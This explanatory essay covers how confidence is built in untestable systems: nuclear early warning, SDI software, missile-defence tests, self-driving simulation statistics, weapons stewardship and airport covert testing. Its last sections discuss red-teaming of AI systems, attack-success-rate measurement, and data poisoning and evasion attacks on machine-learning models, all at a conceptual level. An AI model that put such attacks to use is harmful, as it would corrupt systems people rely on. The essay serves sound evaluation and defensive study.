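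High alert matters because each side's sensors monitor the other side's forces. If American bombers start their engines, the Soviet Union may raise its readiness, and American sensors then pick up what looks like a further sign of attack. Borning therefore treats the two countries' forces as a single system, which becomes more tightly connected as tension rises. American officials saw no Soviet reaction to the alarm of June 3, 1980, but they would not promise reporters that another false alarm couldn't set off such a chain of reactions.

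Borning uses one night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, to show how a crisis affects judgement. American commanders in Europe received four reports: unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. People who expected a war saw a pattern in these reports, and a senior general feared that the combination might trigger NATO's war plan, which meant a massive nuclear attack. In fact, the jets were swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had broken down, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

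The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the closest thing to such a test. False warnings also occurred then, some involving NORAD, and nobody launched a nuclear attack. This is mildly reassuring, but NORAD only began to link its warning sensors into one network in 1972, so the crisis tested a different system.

The argument matters for launch-on-warning, a policy of firing missiles before the enemy's warheads land. In the autumn of 1979, Odom, who later made the calls to Brzezinski, opposed relying on it. He wrote in a memo published by the National Security Archive (2019) that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that American missiles were under attack. Borning expected that a country with such a policy would activate it only in a crisis. A mistake would be most likely then, and the country would be relying on a warning system it hadn't trusted in peacetime.

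### Parnas's argument against a missile shield

In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to destroy Soviet missiles in flight with sensors and weapons, some of them in space. David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked on programs for military aircraft for eight years, joined the panel that advised on SDI's computing. He resigned in June 1985 and explained why in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

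He begins by arguing that software behaves differently from most other engineering products. If a beam holds ten tonnes and holds twelve, it will hold eleven, because a small change in the load causes only a small change in the beam. A program can handle ten targets and twelve but fail at eleven, and it has far too many possible states for anyone to test them all. Engineers can analyse small pieces of a program completely, but the unexpected behaviour comes from how the pieces interact.

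Parnas argued that the planned system's programmers would have to make assumptions about the characteristics of the enemy's missiles and decoys, because these determine how the software recognises a target and filters out noise. The programmers could not know the true characteristics before the battle, and the enemy could change some of them on the day of the battle. He expected this to cause subtle but fatal errors.

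The enemy would also attack the system itself, so nobody could predict which sensors, weapons and communication links would still be working. Engineers can build software that copes with losing some parts, but Parnas had seen this succeed only under conditions that would all be absent in a nuclear attack: past experience showed which failures to expect, failures were rare and independent of each other, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm.

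Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions before its first use. Parnas knew of no large software system that had gone into service without such testing. Even a small change to a military aircraft's software requires ground tests and then flight tests in near-battle conditions, and faults still show up in combat.

Programmers usually repair those faults where they find them. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam programmers left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. Parnas thought that software becomes reliable only through this kind of repair. A nuclear war might be over in an hour or so, which leaves no time for such repairs.

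The software would also have to finish its calculations by fixed deadlines, even though nobody could predict its heaviest load. It would be the largest program anyone had attempted, and different teams would keep changing its parts.

Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". The missile shield might work perfectly the first time, but nobody would have good reason to expect it to.

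### The replies

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, thought that Parnas and his allies were claiming far too much. In *Computing for SDI*, a rough draft from July 1985, he wrote that no law of computer science prevents a program from being reliable just because nobody can test it in wartime. Many programs already had parts for emergencies that were too dangerous or expensive to cause on purpose. Engineers could test such parts in simulations more demanding than reality and prove mathematically that some of them were correct. He admitted that this might take great effort and a long time.

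McCarthy also pointed out that nobody yet knew which sensors and weapons the shield would use, so any estimate of the program's size was a guess. He thought the shield could deter an attack without being perfect.

McCarthy's main example was the software AT&T used to switch telephone calls. It was about as long as the program that a government panel had predicted for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and it had worked when AT&T turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. A second draft, *Statement on SDI* (1985), gives the length of the AT&T software as nearly 50 million lines. McCarthy suspected his colleagues of exaggerating their expertise because they disliked SDI.

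The telephone network is a good counterexample to the claim that large programs never work the first time, but it is a weaker model for a missile shield. AT&T's engineers knew what a telephone call looked like, and once the system was running, they could learn from millions of calls a day. Even so, a faulty update in January 1990 brought down much of the company's long-distance network for nine hours. The mistake was in the code that helped a switch recover from a minor failure, which is the sort of emergency code McCarthy had in mind. Engineers got the network running again the same day, but the operators of a missile shield would not have nine hours to fix a failure during an attack.

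A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification covers everything the program will encounter. A perfect proof of the Thule software would not have prevented the alarm of 1960, because the specification did not account for radar echoes from the moon. A simulation can likewise leave out conditions that its designers did not foresee. American laboratories vouch for nuclear warheads without exploding them, but they can check their calculations against the results of more than a thousand earlier explosions.

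At the end of 1985, the rest of Parnas's panel, known as the Eastport group, criticised the centralised designs that contractors had proposed. It recommended a loosely coupled design instead, in which many battle stations would work mostly on their own. Engineers could then test one station, or a few together, and infer how a hundred would perform. If one station failed, the others would also keep working.

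This is the most useful reply because it changes the design to make testing easier, but it depends on the parts failing independently. Suppose a shield has three layers and each destroys 80% of the warheads that reach it. If the layers fail independently, eight warheads in 1,000 get through. If one kind of decoy fools all three layers, 200 get through. Testing each layer separately would give 80% in both cases. Battle stations that work alone may also all shoot at the same warhead, and sharing data to avoid this can spread errors between them.

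Much of the dispute is about how much confidence a missile shield needs. Parnas judged the shield by Reagan's stated goal of making nuclear weapons obsolete. A country with that goal has to be very sure that its shield will work, and Parnas's argument against that goal is strong. His argument is much weaker against a shield that only has to make an attacker doubt he would succeed. McCarthy's case for that kind of shield requires only that an enemy can't rule out that it works.

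A warning system can't benefit from the lower standard in the same way, because an unreliable warning could start a war, whereas an unreliable shield might still deter an attack. McCarthy is right that no theorem rules out a reliable system, but a government deciding whether to act on a warning needs evidence that this particular system is reliable. Parnas assumes that only realistic use can provide such evidence. This assumption is plausible for anything that depends on what an enemy decides to do, but too strong for the parts of a system that face known physical conditions, such as a radar tracking a single missile.

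### What missile defence has shown since

The United States never built Reagan's shield, but it built smaller defences, and some have been used in combat. The Army's THAAD interceptor, which protects an area against shorter-range missiles, missed on its first six attempts in the 1990s. Engineers redesigned it, and it did much better in later tests. In January 2022, it destroyed a missile fired at the United Arab Emirates. Regional missile defence therefore allows some of the trial and error that Parnas thought essential.

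The system that defends the American homeland against intercontinental missiles has never been used in combat. Its interceptors, based in Alaska and California, release a "kill vehicle" that must collide with a warhead in space. Between October 1999 and December 2023, they hit the target in 12 of 20 tests, excluding one in 2007 in which the target failed and no interceptor launched. With so few tests, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 36% to 81%, and changes to the interceptors over that period add further uncertainty.

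The last four of those tests, between 2014 and 2023, were all hits. The interceptors may have improved, but one that hits only 47% of the time would have a 5% chance of four hits in a row.

The tests were also easier than an attack would be. Testers knew roughly when the target would come and from where, and each test used a single attacking missile. In the July 2000 test, the only decoy was about ten times brighter than the target, to help the computer tell them apart. The decoy failed to deploy and the interceptor's second stage also failed, so the $100 million test showed nothing about telling decoys from warheads. Testers did not use a target with the range of an intercontinental missile until 2017. By the late 2010s, the Pentagon's independent test office judged that the system could stop a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures.

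The military can improve its chances by firing several interceptors at each missile. If each has a 60% chance of hitting and they fail independently, at least one of four will hit 97% of the time. But they may not fail independently. After a miss in December 2010, engineers traced the failure to vibrations that upset the kill vehicle's guidance, and other interceptors of the same model had the same flaw. Firing four of those would have helped much less than firing four that failed independently.

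In May 2025, President Donald Trump announced Golden Dome, a much larger shield that is to include interceptors in orbit. He said it would be ready in about three years, with a success rate very close to 100%. The orbital interceptors are meant to hit missiles while their engines are still burning, which leaves only a few minutes to detect a launch, identify it and fire.

Supporting a claim of 99% success would require 299 successful tests in a row. At the pace of the homeland tests so far, that would take about 360 years, and at $100 million a test it would cost about $30 billion. Golden Dome's builders could test much more often, but their targets would still be imitations of what an enemy might send. Later in May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent test office, which judges such claims, to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size.

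## How far can simulation replace real use?

Nobody can test Golden Dome against a real attack, so its builders will have to simulate most of what it might face. Robotaxi companies can test on real roads, yet they simulate far more miles than they drive. Waymo (2026) reports that by February 2026 its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles on their own and its software had driven billions more in simulation.

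The value of a simulated mile as evidence depends on whether the simulated car and traffic behave like real ones and whether the tester knows how often the simulated situations occur in reality.

### Four ways to simulate a drive

In the simplest simulation, engineers feed the log of a recorded journey into a new version of the software and see what it would have done. But the recorded traffic cannot react, so if the new version brakes a second earlier than the old one, the car behind does not slow down as it would have on the road, and passes through the braking car in the simulation. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes more complex replays in which modelled road users react to the car and the simulator produces new sensor data for the car's new position.

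Producing that sensor data is difficult because the original cameras never saw the road from the new position. Waymo reports that scenes reconstructed from recordings break down visually when the simulated route departs too far from the original. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a paper from the chipmaker, describes the same limitation for new or fast-changing scenes. Engineers must also choose which of their millions of recorded miles to replay. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes an automated "critic" that searches the logs for interesting or problematic moments.

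Engineers can also write a scenario from scratch. They might start with a sentence such as "a car cuts in from the right", set ranges for speed, distance and weather, and then choose exact values for a test. With six quantities and ten possible values for each, this one sentence gives a million possible tests. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that developers may end up tuning a car to pass the chosen tests, and that a pass is weak evidence about similar situations that were not tested.

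Reconstructions of fatal crashes test software in situations known to be deadly. In a 2021 study, John Scanlon and other Waymo researchers simulated 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. When the software replaced the driver who had started the crash, it avoided all 52 crashes. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 32 of 39, made four less severe and made no difference in three, in which another vehicle hit its car from behind.

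These are good results, but human drivers caused every crash in the set. A perfect score in the first role may largely reflect that software doesn't get drunk or run red lights. The set also can't include crashes that only a self-driving car would cause, such as one resulting from Waymo's school-bus fault.

The newest simulators generate scenes instead of reconstructing them. In February 2026, Waymo announced its World Model, which builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge collection of videos to produce interactive 3D scenes. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce both camera images and readings from lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. An engineer can change the car's route, move other road users or type a request for snow. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex. The model can also turn an ordinary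 dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have sensed.

Generated scenes could help with situations the fleet has never met, but Waymo's announcement gives no figures on how closely they match real ones. The model learned what a tornado looks like from videos, which don't record what a lidar would measure in flying debris. Engineers also have to decide what the car should do in each scene. One of Waymo's examples was a flooded street, and two months later one of its cars drove into a flooded road in San Antonio.

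### Why rare crashes take so many runs

Suppose a car crashes in one of every million encounters with other traffic, and a tester wants to measure this rate in a perfectly accurate simulator. She runs n random encounters and divides the number of crashes by n. If the true probability is p, she expects np crashes, give or take about √(np). The relative error is therefore:

√(np) / np = 1 / √(np)

For a typical error of 10%, np has to be 100, so she needs 100/p runs, or 100 million. A 95% margin of 10% would take nearly four times as many. If each encounter lasts ten seconds, 100 million runs would take one computer about 32 years at normal speed. A thousand computers would need 12 days. A large company can do this occasionally, but hardly after every software change.

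Nothing happens in almost all of these runs. Importance sampling saves time by making dangerous encounters more common in the test than on the road, then giving each one a smaller weight in the result:

weight = probability on the road / probability in the test

Suppose the car only crashes when another vehicle cuts in close and brakes. Such cut-ins happen in one of 100,000 encounters, and the car crashes in 10% of them, which gives the overall rate of one in a million. The tester makes half of her simulated encounters close cut-ins. Each close cut-in gets a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5, or 0.00002. In 2,000 runs she should see about 1,000 close cut-ins and 100 crashes. She multiplies the 100 crashes by 0.00002, divides by 2,000 runs and gets one in a million again.

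The number of runs she needs now depends on the share r that end in a crash. If all crashes have the same weight, she needs 100 × (1 − r) / r runs for a 10% error.

| How the tester chooses encounters | Runs that end in a crash | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| As often as they occur on the road | 1 in a million | 100 million |
| Close cut-ins half the time | 5% | 1,900 |
| Only close cut-ins | 10% | 900 |
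| Cut-ins so difficult that half cause a crash | 50% | 100 |

In theory, a tester could simulate only encounters that end in a crash, choosing each in proportion to its probability on the road. Every run would then give the same estimate of the crash rate, so one run would be enough. But she would already have to know the crash rate to weight the runs correctly.

A poor choice of which encounters to oversample can slow the test or, worse, produce a wrong estimate that looks precise. Suppose low sun also blinds the car's cameras and causes a crash in one of every million ordinary encounters. The true crash rate is now two in a million, but the tester, unaware of the second problem, still makes half of her 1,900 runs close cut-ins. She has only about a 0.1% chance of seeing a low-sun crash among the 950 ordinary runs. If she sees none, she will estimate about one in a million, half the true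 rate, with an apparent error of only 10%. If she sees one, that run has a weight of about 2, and her estimate jumps to roughly 1,000 in a million.

Her estimates would be correct on average over a huge number of repeated tests. But she runs the test once and calculates the error from those same runs, so the error can't account for a crash that none of them included. She can reduce this problem by keeping a good share of ordinary encounters in the test, but she would again need millions of runs to find the low-sun crash reliably.

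Shuo Feng and colleagues published the best-known demonstration of this approach for cars in *Nature* in 2023. They trained the simulated drivers around the test car to make dangerous moves at chosen moments, and tracked the probabilities of those moves so that they could correct for them. Ordinary machine learning had struggled with this task because the few useful moments in traffic get lost among the uneventful ones. Feng's team removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They then drove a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks while its software also received virtual traffic. They could estimate its crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary testing.

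At the upper end, 100 million runs become 1,000. But the researchers measured the crash rate in their own model of traffic, and a faster test doesn't make that model more accurate. If real drivers sometimes do something that the simulated ones never do, the test will miss it. Salako and Muhammad similarly note that this family of methods usually needs a validated model of traffic or a validated simulator.

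### When to stop testing

ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that can arise even when no part of the car is broken, gives road testers a clear rule for when to stop. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), it amounts to the 3/n rule at 95% confidence. The car fails if a hazardous event occurs before the test distance is completed. The tester also has to argue that her routes cover the relevant hazards, including unknown ones, which is much harder than driving the distance.

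Scenario testing has no generally accepted rule of this kind. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that it needs one, along with estimates of the remaining risk and a way to measure how the simulator's inaccuracies affect those estimates. One of them, Lorenzo Strigini, argued in 1993 that testing can't demonstrate very low failure rates.

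Companies often decide when to stop testing by coverage, the share of scenario types they have tested, but coverage doesn't measure risk. Suppose engineers divide all driving into 1,000 types of scenario and test one example of each. A car that fails in one of every 1,000 scenarios, with failures spread evenly over the types, would have a 37% chance of passing every test. The company could then claim 100% coverage for a car that fails about every ten hours if it meets 100 scenarios an hour.

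Zhao and colleagues propose measuring the probability that the car fails in a randomly chosen scenario, which is the sum of the real frequencies of all the scenarios in which it fails. If one in 10,000 scenarios is a roundabout in heavy rain, and the car fails in 1% of those, this weakness adds one failure per million scenarios. To show with 95% confidence that the car meets a target of fewer than one failure per million scenarios, a tester needs three million random scenarios without a failure. If she picks difficult scenarios instead, she has to weight them by their real frequency, as in importance sampling.

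The frequencies also matter when engineers decide what to repair. Zhao and colleagues point out that difficult scenarios may mostly uncover faults that each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years. Repairing 1,000 of these would prevent as many failures as repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years, and ordinary driving is more likely to reveal that more frequent fault.

In these models, which are only proofs of concept, neither scenario testing nor random driving is always better. People usually think of scenario tests as a way to find faults and random driving as a way to decide whether a car is ready. Each can also serve the other purpose to some extent, but a scenario test can support a claim about risk only if the tester knows how common the scenarios are.

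### Checking the simulator against the road

To validate a simulator, engineers use it to predict real drives, compare the predictions with what happened, and correct the model. Suppose it predicts that a car will stop within 31 metres on a wet road, and the real car takes 35. The engineers may find that they overestimated the tyres' grip. After correcting this, they need to test the model against new drives at other speeds and on other surfaces, because it has been adjusted to fit the old ones.

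Some parts of a simulator are much easier to check than others. Engineers can measure brakes and tyres on a track as often as they like. They can also run the car's detection software on real and simulated images of the same street and see whether it misses the same pedestrians. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think engineers can validate sensing efficiently using large sets of recorded data with known answers, but that planning is much harder to validate because other drivers respond to what the car does.

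Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue against relying on simulators for planning because a simulator can be accurate for one version of the software and wrong for the next. Suppose engineers have confirmed that a simulator predicts the current version's crash rate to within one in a billion, and they then install a new version that, one time in 100 million, does something so odd that human drivers get confused and crash. The simulated drivers may not react this way, because the old version never did anything similar and nobody had a reason to model it. The simulator would then miss a crash rate ten times the error the engineers had confirmed. They conclude that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving software itself.

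This argument is convincing for extremely low crash rates but too strong as a general claim. If a new version of the driving software differs only in how it brakes for red lights, a simulator that has been well tested on braking and traffic lights is still useful. A simulator can also reveal a dangerous fault even if it isn't accurate enough to measure how often the fault causes a crash.

Under the 3/n rule, engineers who want to show that the simulator gives the wrong outcome in fewer than one in 1,000 real encounters need about 3,000 real encounters in which it was right every time. If the simulator predicts one crash in ten million encounters but the engineers have checked it against only 3,000, its errors could easily be larger than the risk it predicts.

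### Adding a few real drives to many simulated ones

Engineers can use even an imperfect simulator to get more information out of real drives. Luo and colleagues do this with a statistical method called control variates. They start by pairing real drives with simulations of the same situations.

Suppose a company wants to know how often its car brakes hard. In 100 real drives, the car brakes hard 3.0 times per 100 miles. Simulations of the same drives give 2.4, while simulations of 10,000 other drives from the same roads give 2.9. The lower simulated figure for the 100 drives suggests they were probably easier than average. The company therefore adds the 0.5 difference between the simulated figures to the real rate and gets 3.5. The simulator underestimates hard braking, but the same error affects both simulated figures and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

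In general, the estimate is:

real average + β × (average of all other simulations − average of the paired simulations)

The multiplier β, which is 1 in this example, sets the size of the correction. Its best value depends on how closely the real and simulated results vary together. If ρ is their correlation, n the number of real drives and k the number of additional simulations, the best correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by:

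1 − [k / (k + n)] × ρ²

With a correlation of 0.9 and a very large number of simulations, 19 real drives are as informative as 100 would be without the simulator. With a correlation of 0.5, the company would need 75. With no correlation, the simulations don't help.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on a public set of driving data, on a simulator meant to predict real driving, and on a four-legged robot. In one of the driving comparisons, 138 paired samples gave as precise an estimate as 807 samples without simulations, a reduction in variance of about 83%. By the formula, this requires a correlation of at least 0.91. They increased the correlation by training a model to predict the real result from the simulated one. The pairs used to train the model can't also be used to calculate the result, which leaves fewer for that calculation.

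The method suits events that happen often, such as hard braking or a small gap to the car ahead. If none of the 138 real drives includes a crash, the real crash counts are all zero, so their calculated correlation with the simulator's results is also zero. The correction then disappears, and the estimated crash rate is zero. Luo and colleagues say that validation also needs tests for rare extremes and known types of failure.

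An assessor could instead count simulated miles among the imaginary tests that the model by Morton and colleagues starts with. In the simplest case, if she accepts that a simulation is worth 100 million real miles without a death, the real miles needed to match the human death rate fall from 275 million to 175 million. It is hard to decide how much credit to give, because a billion simulated miles might be worth 100 million real ones or almost none, and she can't use the model to work out which without a separate check of the simulator.

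### What a simulated attack lacks

Driving logs show how often other cars cut in, how closely they follow and how often it rains. Testers need these frequencies to weight their simulations. The logs also record what happened next, so testers can check the simulator against them. For a nuclear attack, testers have neither the frequencies nor the outcomes.

Suppose a warning system detects 99.9% of simulated attacks that use only intercontinental missiles, but only 60% of those that begin with jamming and missiles from submarines. If one attack in ten is of the second kind, the system detects about 96% of attacks overall. If half are, it detects about 80%. Even a million simulations of each kind would not show which figure is right, because there is no record of past attacks to show how common each kind is. An enemy who knows about the weakness will choose the second kind, so the figure that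 matters may be 60%. That 60% is itself accurate only if the simulator reproduces the effects of jamming correctly.

Testers can use test launches and the Iranian barrages of 2024 to validate some parts of an attack simulation, but not its assumptions about the enemy's plan, the damage to the network or the decisions of frightened people. War games can include people, but the enemy in them is still invented.

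Simulation is still a good way to find faults in warning systems. If the software misses a simulated attack that an enemy could plausibly launch, engineers should fix the fault even if they don't know how likely that attack is.

### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The American nuclear arsenal is the best-developed example of keeping confidence in a system without fully testing it. The United States carried out its last explosive nuclear test in September 1992. Since the mid-1990s, the directors of its three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, have assessed every year whether the weapons are still safe and reliable, and whether the country needs to resume explosive testing.

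Simulations of nuclear weapons start from the records of more than 1,000 past explosions. Scientists run their computer codes on old designs and compare the results with measurements from those tests. They also do new experiments on parts of the process. At Los Alamos, they take X-ray images of imploding mock weapons that contain another metal in place of plutonium. In tunnels in Nevada, they compress real plutonium with explosives but keep it below the point at which a chain reaction could sustain itself. At Livermore, they fire lasers at tiny capsules of hydrogen fuel, and in December 2022 one capsule released more fusion energy than the lasers had delivered to the target. Technicians also take apart a sample of weapons every year to look for signs of ageing.

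The laboratories then compare margins with uncertainties. A modern weapon has two stages, and the first has to release enough energy to set off the second. The margin is the amount by which the first stage's expected energy exceeds that minimum. Suppose, in made-up units, that scientists expect 10 and the minimum is 7. If the known uncertainties add up to 1, the margin of 3 is three times the uncertainty. If ageing lowers the expected energy to 9 and raises the uncertainty to 1.5, the ratio falls to 1.3. The weapon should still work, but engineers would want to restore the margin, for example by more frequently replacing the hydrogen gas that boosts the first stage.

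With this method, scientists can add up only the uncertainties they know about. They also have to be careful with codes they adjusted to match past explosions, because a correction that works well for a design in the archive may fail for a new one. For decades, the codes needed a hand-adjusted correction to match the energy recorded in some old tests, until the Livermore physicist Omar Hurricane found an explanation. In 2007, JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, found that the plan for certifying a proposed new warhead without an explosive test needed further work. Congress stopped funding the warhead soon afterwards, although it had other objections as well.

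Missile-warning engineers can't copy most of this. Weapons scientists have records of many nuclear explosions, the event they need to predict. Plutonium also obeys the same physical laws as it did in 1992, whereas an enemy may look for weaknesses in a warning system. A radar engineer can state a margin for the strength of an echo because she knows how strong it must be for the radar to detect it, but she can't state one for how far an enemy's plan can differ from her assumptions before the crew dismisses a real attack as a malfunction.

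The US practice of assessing its nuclear weapons without explosive tests came under political pressure in October 2025, when President Trump said he had ordered the testing of nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions and would check the other parts of a weapon. Up to then, the laboratories' annual assessments had found no technical need to resume explosive tests.

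### How regulators combine the evidence

The United Nations rules on self-driving cars adopted in June 2026 call for simulation, track tests and real use. UN News reports that simulators and other test environments must meet strict criteria for credibility, and that automated driving must be at least as good as a competent human's. Manufacturers also need an audited system for managing safety, and their vehicles must record safety data. The monitoring required after approval lets manufacturers and regulators check whether the simulations were right.

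The rules exist in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) explains that, under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China, which don't belong to that agreement, voted for the same rules under a 1998 agreement that doesn't oblige countries to recognise each other's approvals.

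The 1958 version wasn't yet in force in late 2026. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated July 30, the parties have six months to object to what is to become Regulation No. 185. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them, at least 13 of the 62, object. A UN official told AFP that he expected it to take effect in January 2027, which fits this timetable. UN News had given a date about a month after the vote.

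The June vote didn't change American rules by itself either. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, but can decline if it gives a reason in writing.

The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles set criteria for judging simulator results and specify which data manufacturers must report once the vehicles are in use, according to the text on EUR-Lex. The European Commission amended the rules in March 2026. China is preparing a mandatory standard. Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026) reports that it covers the core of the UN rules and adds a uniform set of test scenarios. A fixed set makes manufacturers easier to compare, though it also makes it easier for them to tune their cars to the test.

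Regulators have not yet agreed on how accurate a simulator must be. The UN's draft guidance on the new rules covers ways to assess a simulator's credibility, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that a vote is expected in March. It also reports that the open questions at a separate UN workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual ones included levels of credibility, uncertainties and safety margins. Until regulators settle these questions, the best check on a manufacturer's simulator will be its own cars' record on the road.

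## What can red teams and exercises find, and what can they not measure?

A simulator's designers can't foresee everything, so developers also ask other people to look for what the designers missed. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately search for inputs or situations that make a system fail. The name comes from military exercises, in which a red team plays the enemy.

A red team finds failures so that engineers can repair them. It doesn't estimate how often a system fails in use, although people often read its results that way.

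### Ten failures and no failure rate

Suppose a red team spends a week attacking software that picks out missiles in radar data, and finds ten inputs that the software gets wrong. There may be only ten such inputs or ten million, since the team may have run out of time. If the team tried 200 inputs, the software failed on 5% of them, but that doesn't show how often it would fail in ordinary use, because the team chose inputs that looked likely to cause errors. Outside the test, such inputs might turn up once in a million times, or never until an enemy sends them.

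A test that finds no failures has similar limits. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such attempts would succeed. This applies only to attempts by the same team with the same skills, tools and time, and not to methods the team didn't try. Also, 300 variations on one idea don't count as 300 independent attempts.

AI developers nevertheless often compare systems by their attack success rates, the share of attacks that work. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many of these comparisons mean little. Before comparing rates, testers have to state what counts as success, which goals the attackers pursue and how often, and what the attackers know and can do. Comparisons between red-team results are often as mismatched as a comparison of two-year survival on a new drug with three-year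 survival on an old one, which nobody would make in medicine.

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 40% chance of working at least once in 50 tries (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). One tester could report 1% and another 40% for the same attack on the same system.

Errors by the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, can also distort the measured success rate. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed against one system and 2% against another, making the second twice as vulnerable. If the judge wrongly counts 2% of failed attacks as successes, the measured rates are about 3% and 4%, so the second system appears only a third more vulnerable.

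### Undercover at the airport

Undercover testers at airports know how many items they hid, so unlike most red teams, they can calculate a failure rate as well as list the failures.

The best-known American result became public in June 2015. Techdirt's *TSA* reports that undercover inspectors got forbidden items past Transportation Security Administration screeners 96% of the time. 50SKYSHADES's *Homeland Security lambasts TSA for layers of security simply missing* links to a news story that counted 67 failures in 70 tests, which is also about 96%, but neither figure is official.

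John Roth, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, could not give Congress a number for his office's latest round of tests because the results were secret. Roth (2015) testified that his testers had examined whole checkpoints in real conditions and got consistent results at every airport. Equipment and procedures failed, and people made mistakes. The Washington Times (2015) reported that the testers visited eight airports.

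Taken at face value, 67 misses in 70 tests put the miss rate between about 88% and 99% (a 95% range). The range allows for chance but applies only to the items these testers carried and the hiding places they chose. A real attacker might be clumsier or more skilled. The TSA complained about the earlier tests, and Techdirt reports that people without special knowledge or training carried out the next round. Roth still called the results "disappointing and troubling".

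According to Defense Daily, Roth told a House committee that the TSA's own undercover tests had produced very similar results. This makes the finding more credible, since an agency has little reason to exaggerate its own failures.

The tests found problems much faster than the TSA solved them. In *Frustrated Travelers*, Roth (2016) counted eight covert audits of passenger and baggage screening since 2004. The disclosure of test results in June 2015 led to the removal of the TSA's acting director. In November 2017, press reports based on an unnamed source put the failure rate in a later round at around 80%. Without the classified details, outsiders can't tell whether screening improved or the tests became easier.

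### False threats in live work

A screener may work for years without meeting an undercover tester. Many airports therefore also use threat injection, in which software adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The software records whether the screener reports it. If she does, she sees a message that the threat was artificial, and she checks the bag again without the added picture.

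These records cover large numbers of insertions on ordinary shifts and show how often screeners notice the pictures in the software's library. The insertions also give screeners practice at finding something they would otherwise hardly ever see. In a laboratory experiment published in 2005 by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

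Threat injection doesn't test the scanner, because the software adds the picture after the X-rays have passed through the bag. Screeners can also learn to recognise the insertions. The same pistol may come back every few weeks, or an inserted knife may stick out past the edge of a suitcase. A screener who has learned the library's pictures could notice 95% of them and still miss most weapons of a kind she has never seen. Managers can replace the pictures regularly and compare the scores with the results of covert tests.

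Inserting false threats is riskier in missile warning. If a crew saw a false attack every week and a real one once a century, it would see about 5,200 false attacks for every real one, and it might reasonably assume that the next one was also an exercise. On September 11, 2001, when civilian air traffic controllers called the military about a hijacked airliner, the military first asked whether the hijacking was real or an exercise.

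People can also mistake an exercise for the real thing. In January 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency agency ran an unannounced drill. The recorded message included the word "exercise" but also the sentence "This is not a drill." One employee, who said he had believed the message was real, sent a missile warning to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction.

Engineers can reduce this danger by attaching a label to each false signal. The operator doesn't see the label, but every computer that could relay the alarm checks for it and blocks the signal. Someone who knows about the test can stand by to stop it, and the system can reveal that the alarm was false as soon as the operator has responded. Without these barriers, test data can reach live screens, as happened at NORAD in 1979. But the barriers end the test just before anyone acts on the alarm, so the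 test can't show what commanders would do next.

### Opponents who adapt

An attacker can target a sensor or the software that interprets its data. Jamming hides a missile's echo in noise, while decoys give the radar false targets. Saltini describes two kinds of attack on machine-learning software. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training examples so that the model learns a wrong pattern. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model so that the model misclassifies it. SIPRI lists vulnerability to cyberattack among the factors that may slow the adoption of AI in nuclear forces.

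Evasion can work even with very small changes to the input. Suppose a program adds up the values of 10,000 pixels and reports a missile if the total passes a threshold. Random noise that moves each pixel up or down by one unit mostly cancels out, and typically changes the total by about 100, the square root of 10,000. An attacker who moves every pixel by one unit in the same direction changes the total by 10,000. Real models are more complicated, and the attacker has to know or guess how much each pixel affects the result. But however many tests a program passes in rain, glare and static, it can still be easy to fool on purpose.

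Defences that work against known attacks often fail against new ones. In 2018, the computer scientists Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences for image classifiers, all from papers accepted at one leading conference. They designed attacks for each defence and broke six completely and a seventh partially.

An opponent who adapts also makes a good record less informative. If screeners catch 95% of smuggled knives, smugglers have a reason to copy the methods that got the other 5% through, and the catch rate may fall even though the screeners are as good as before.

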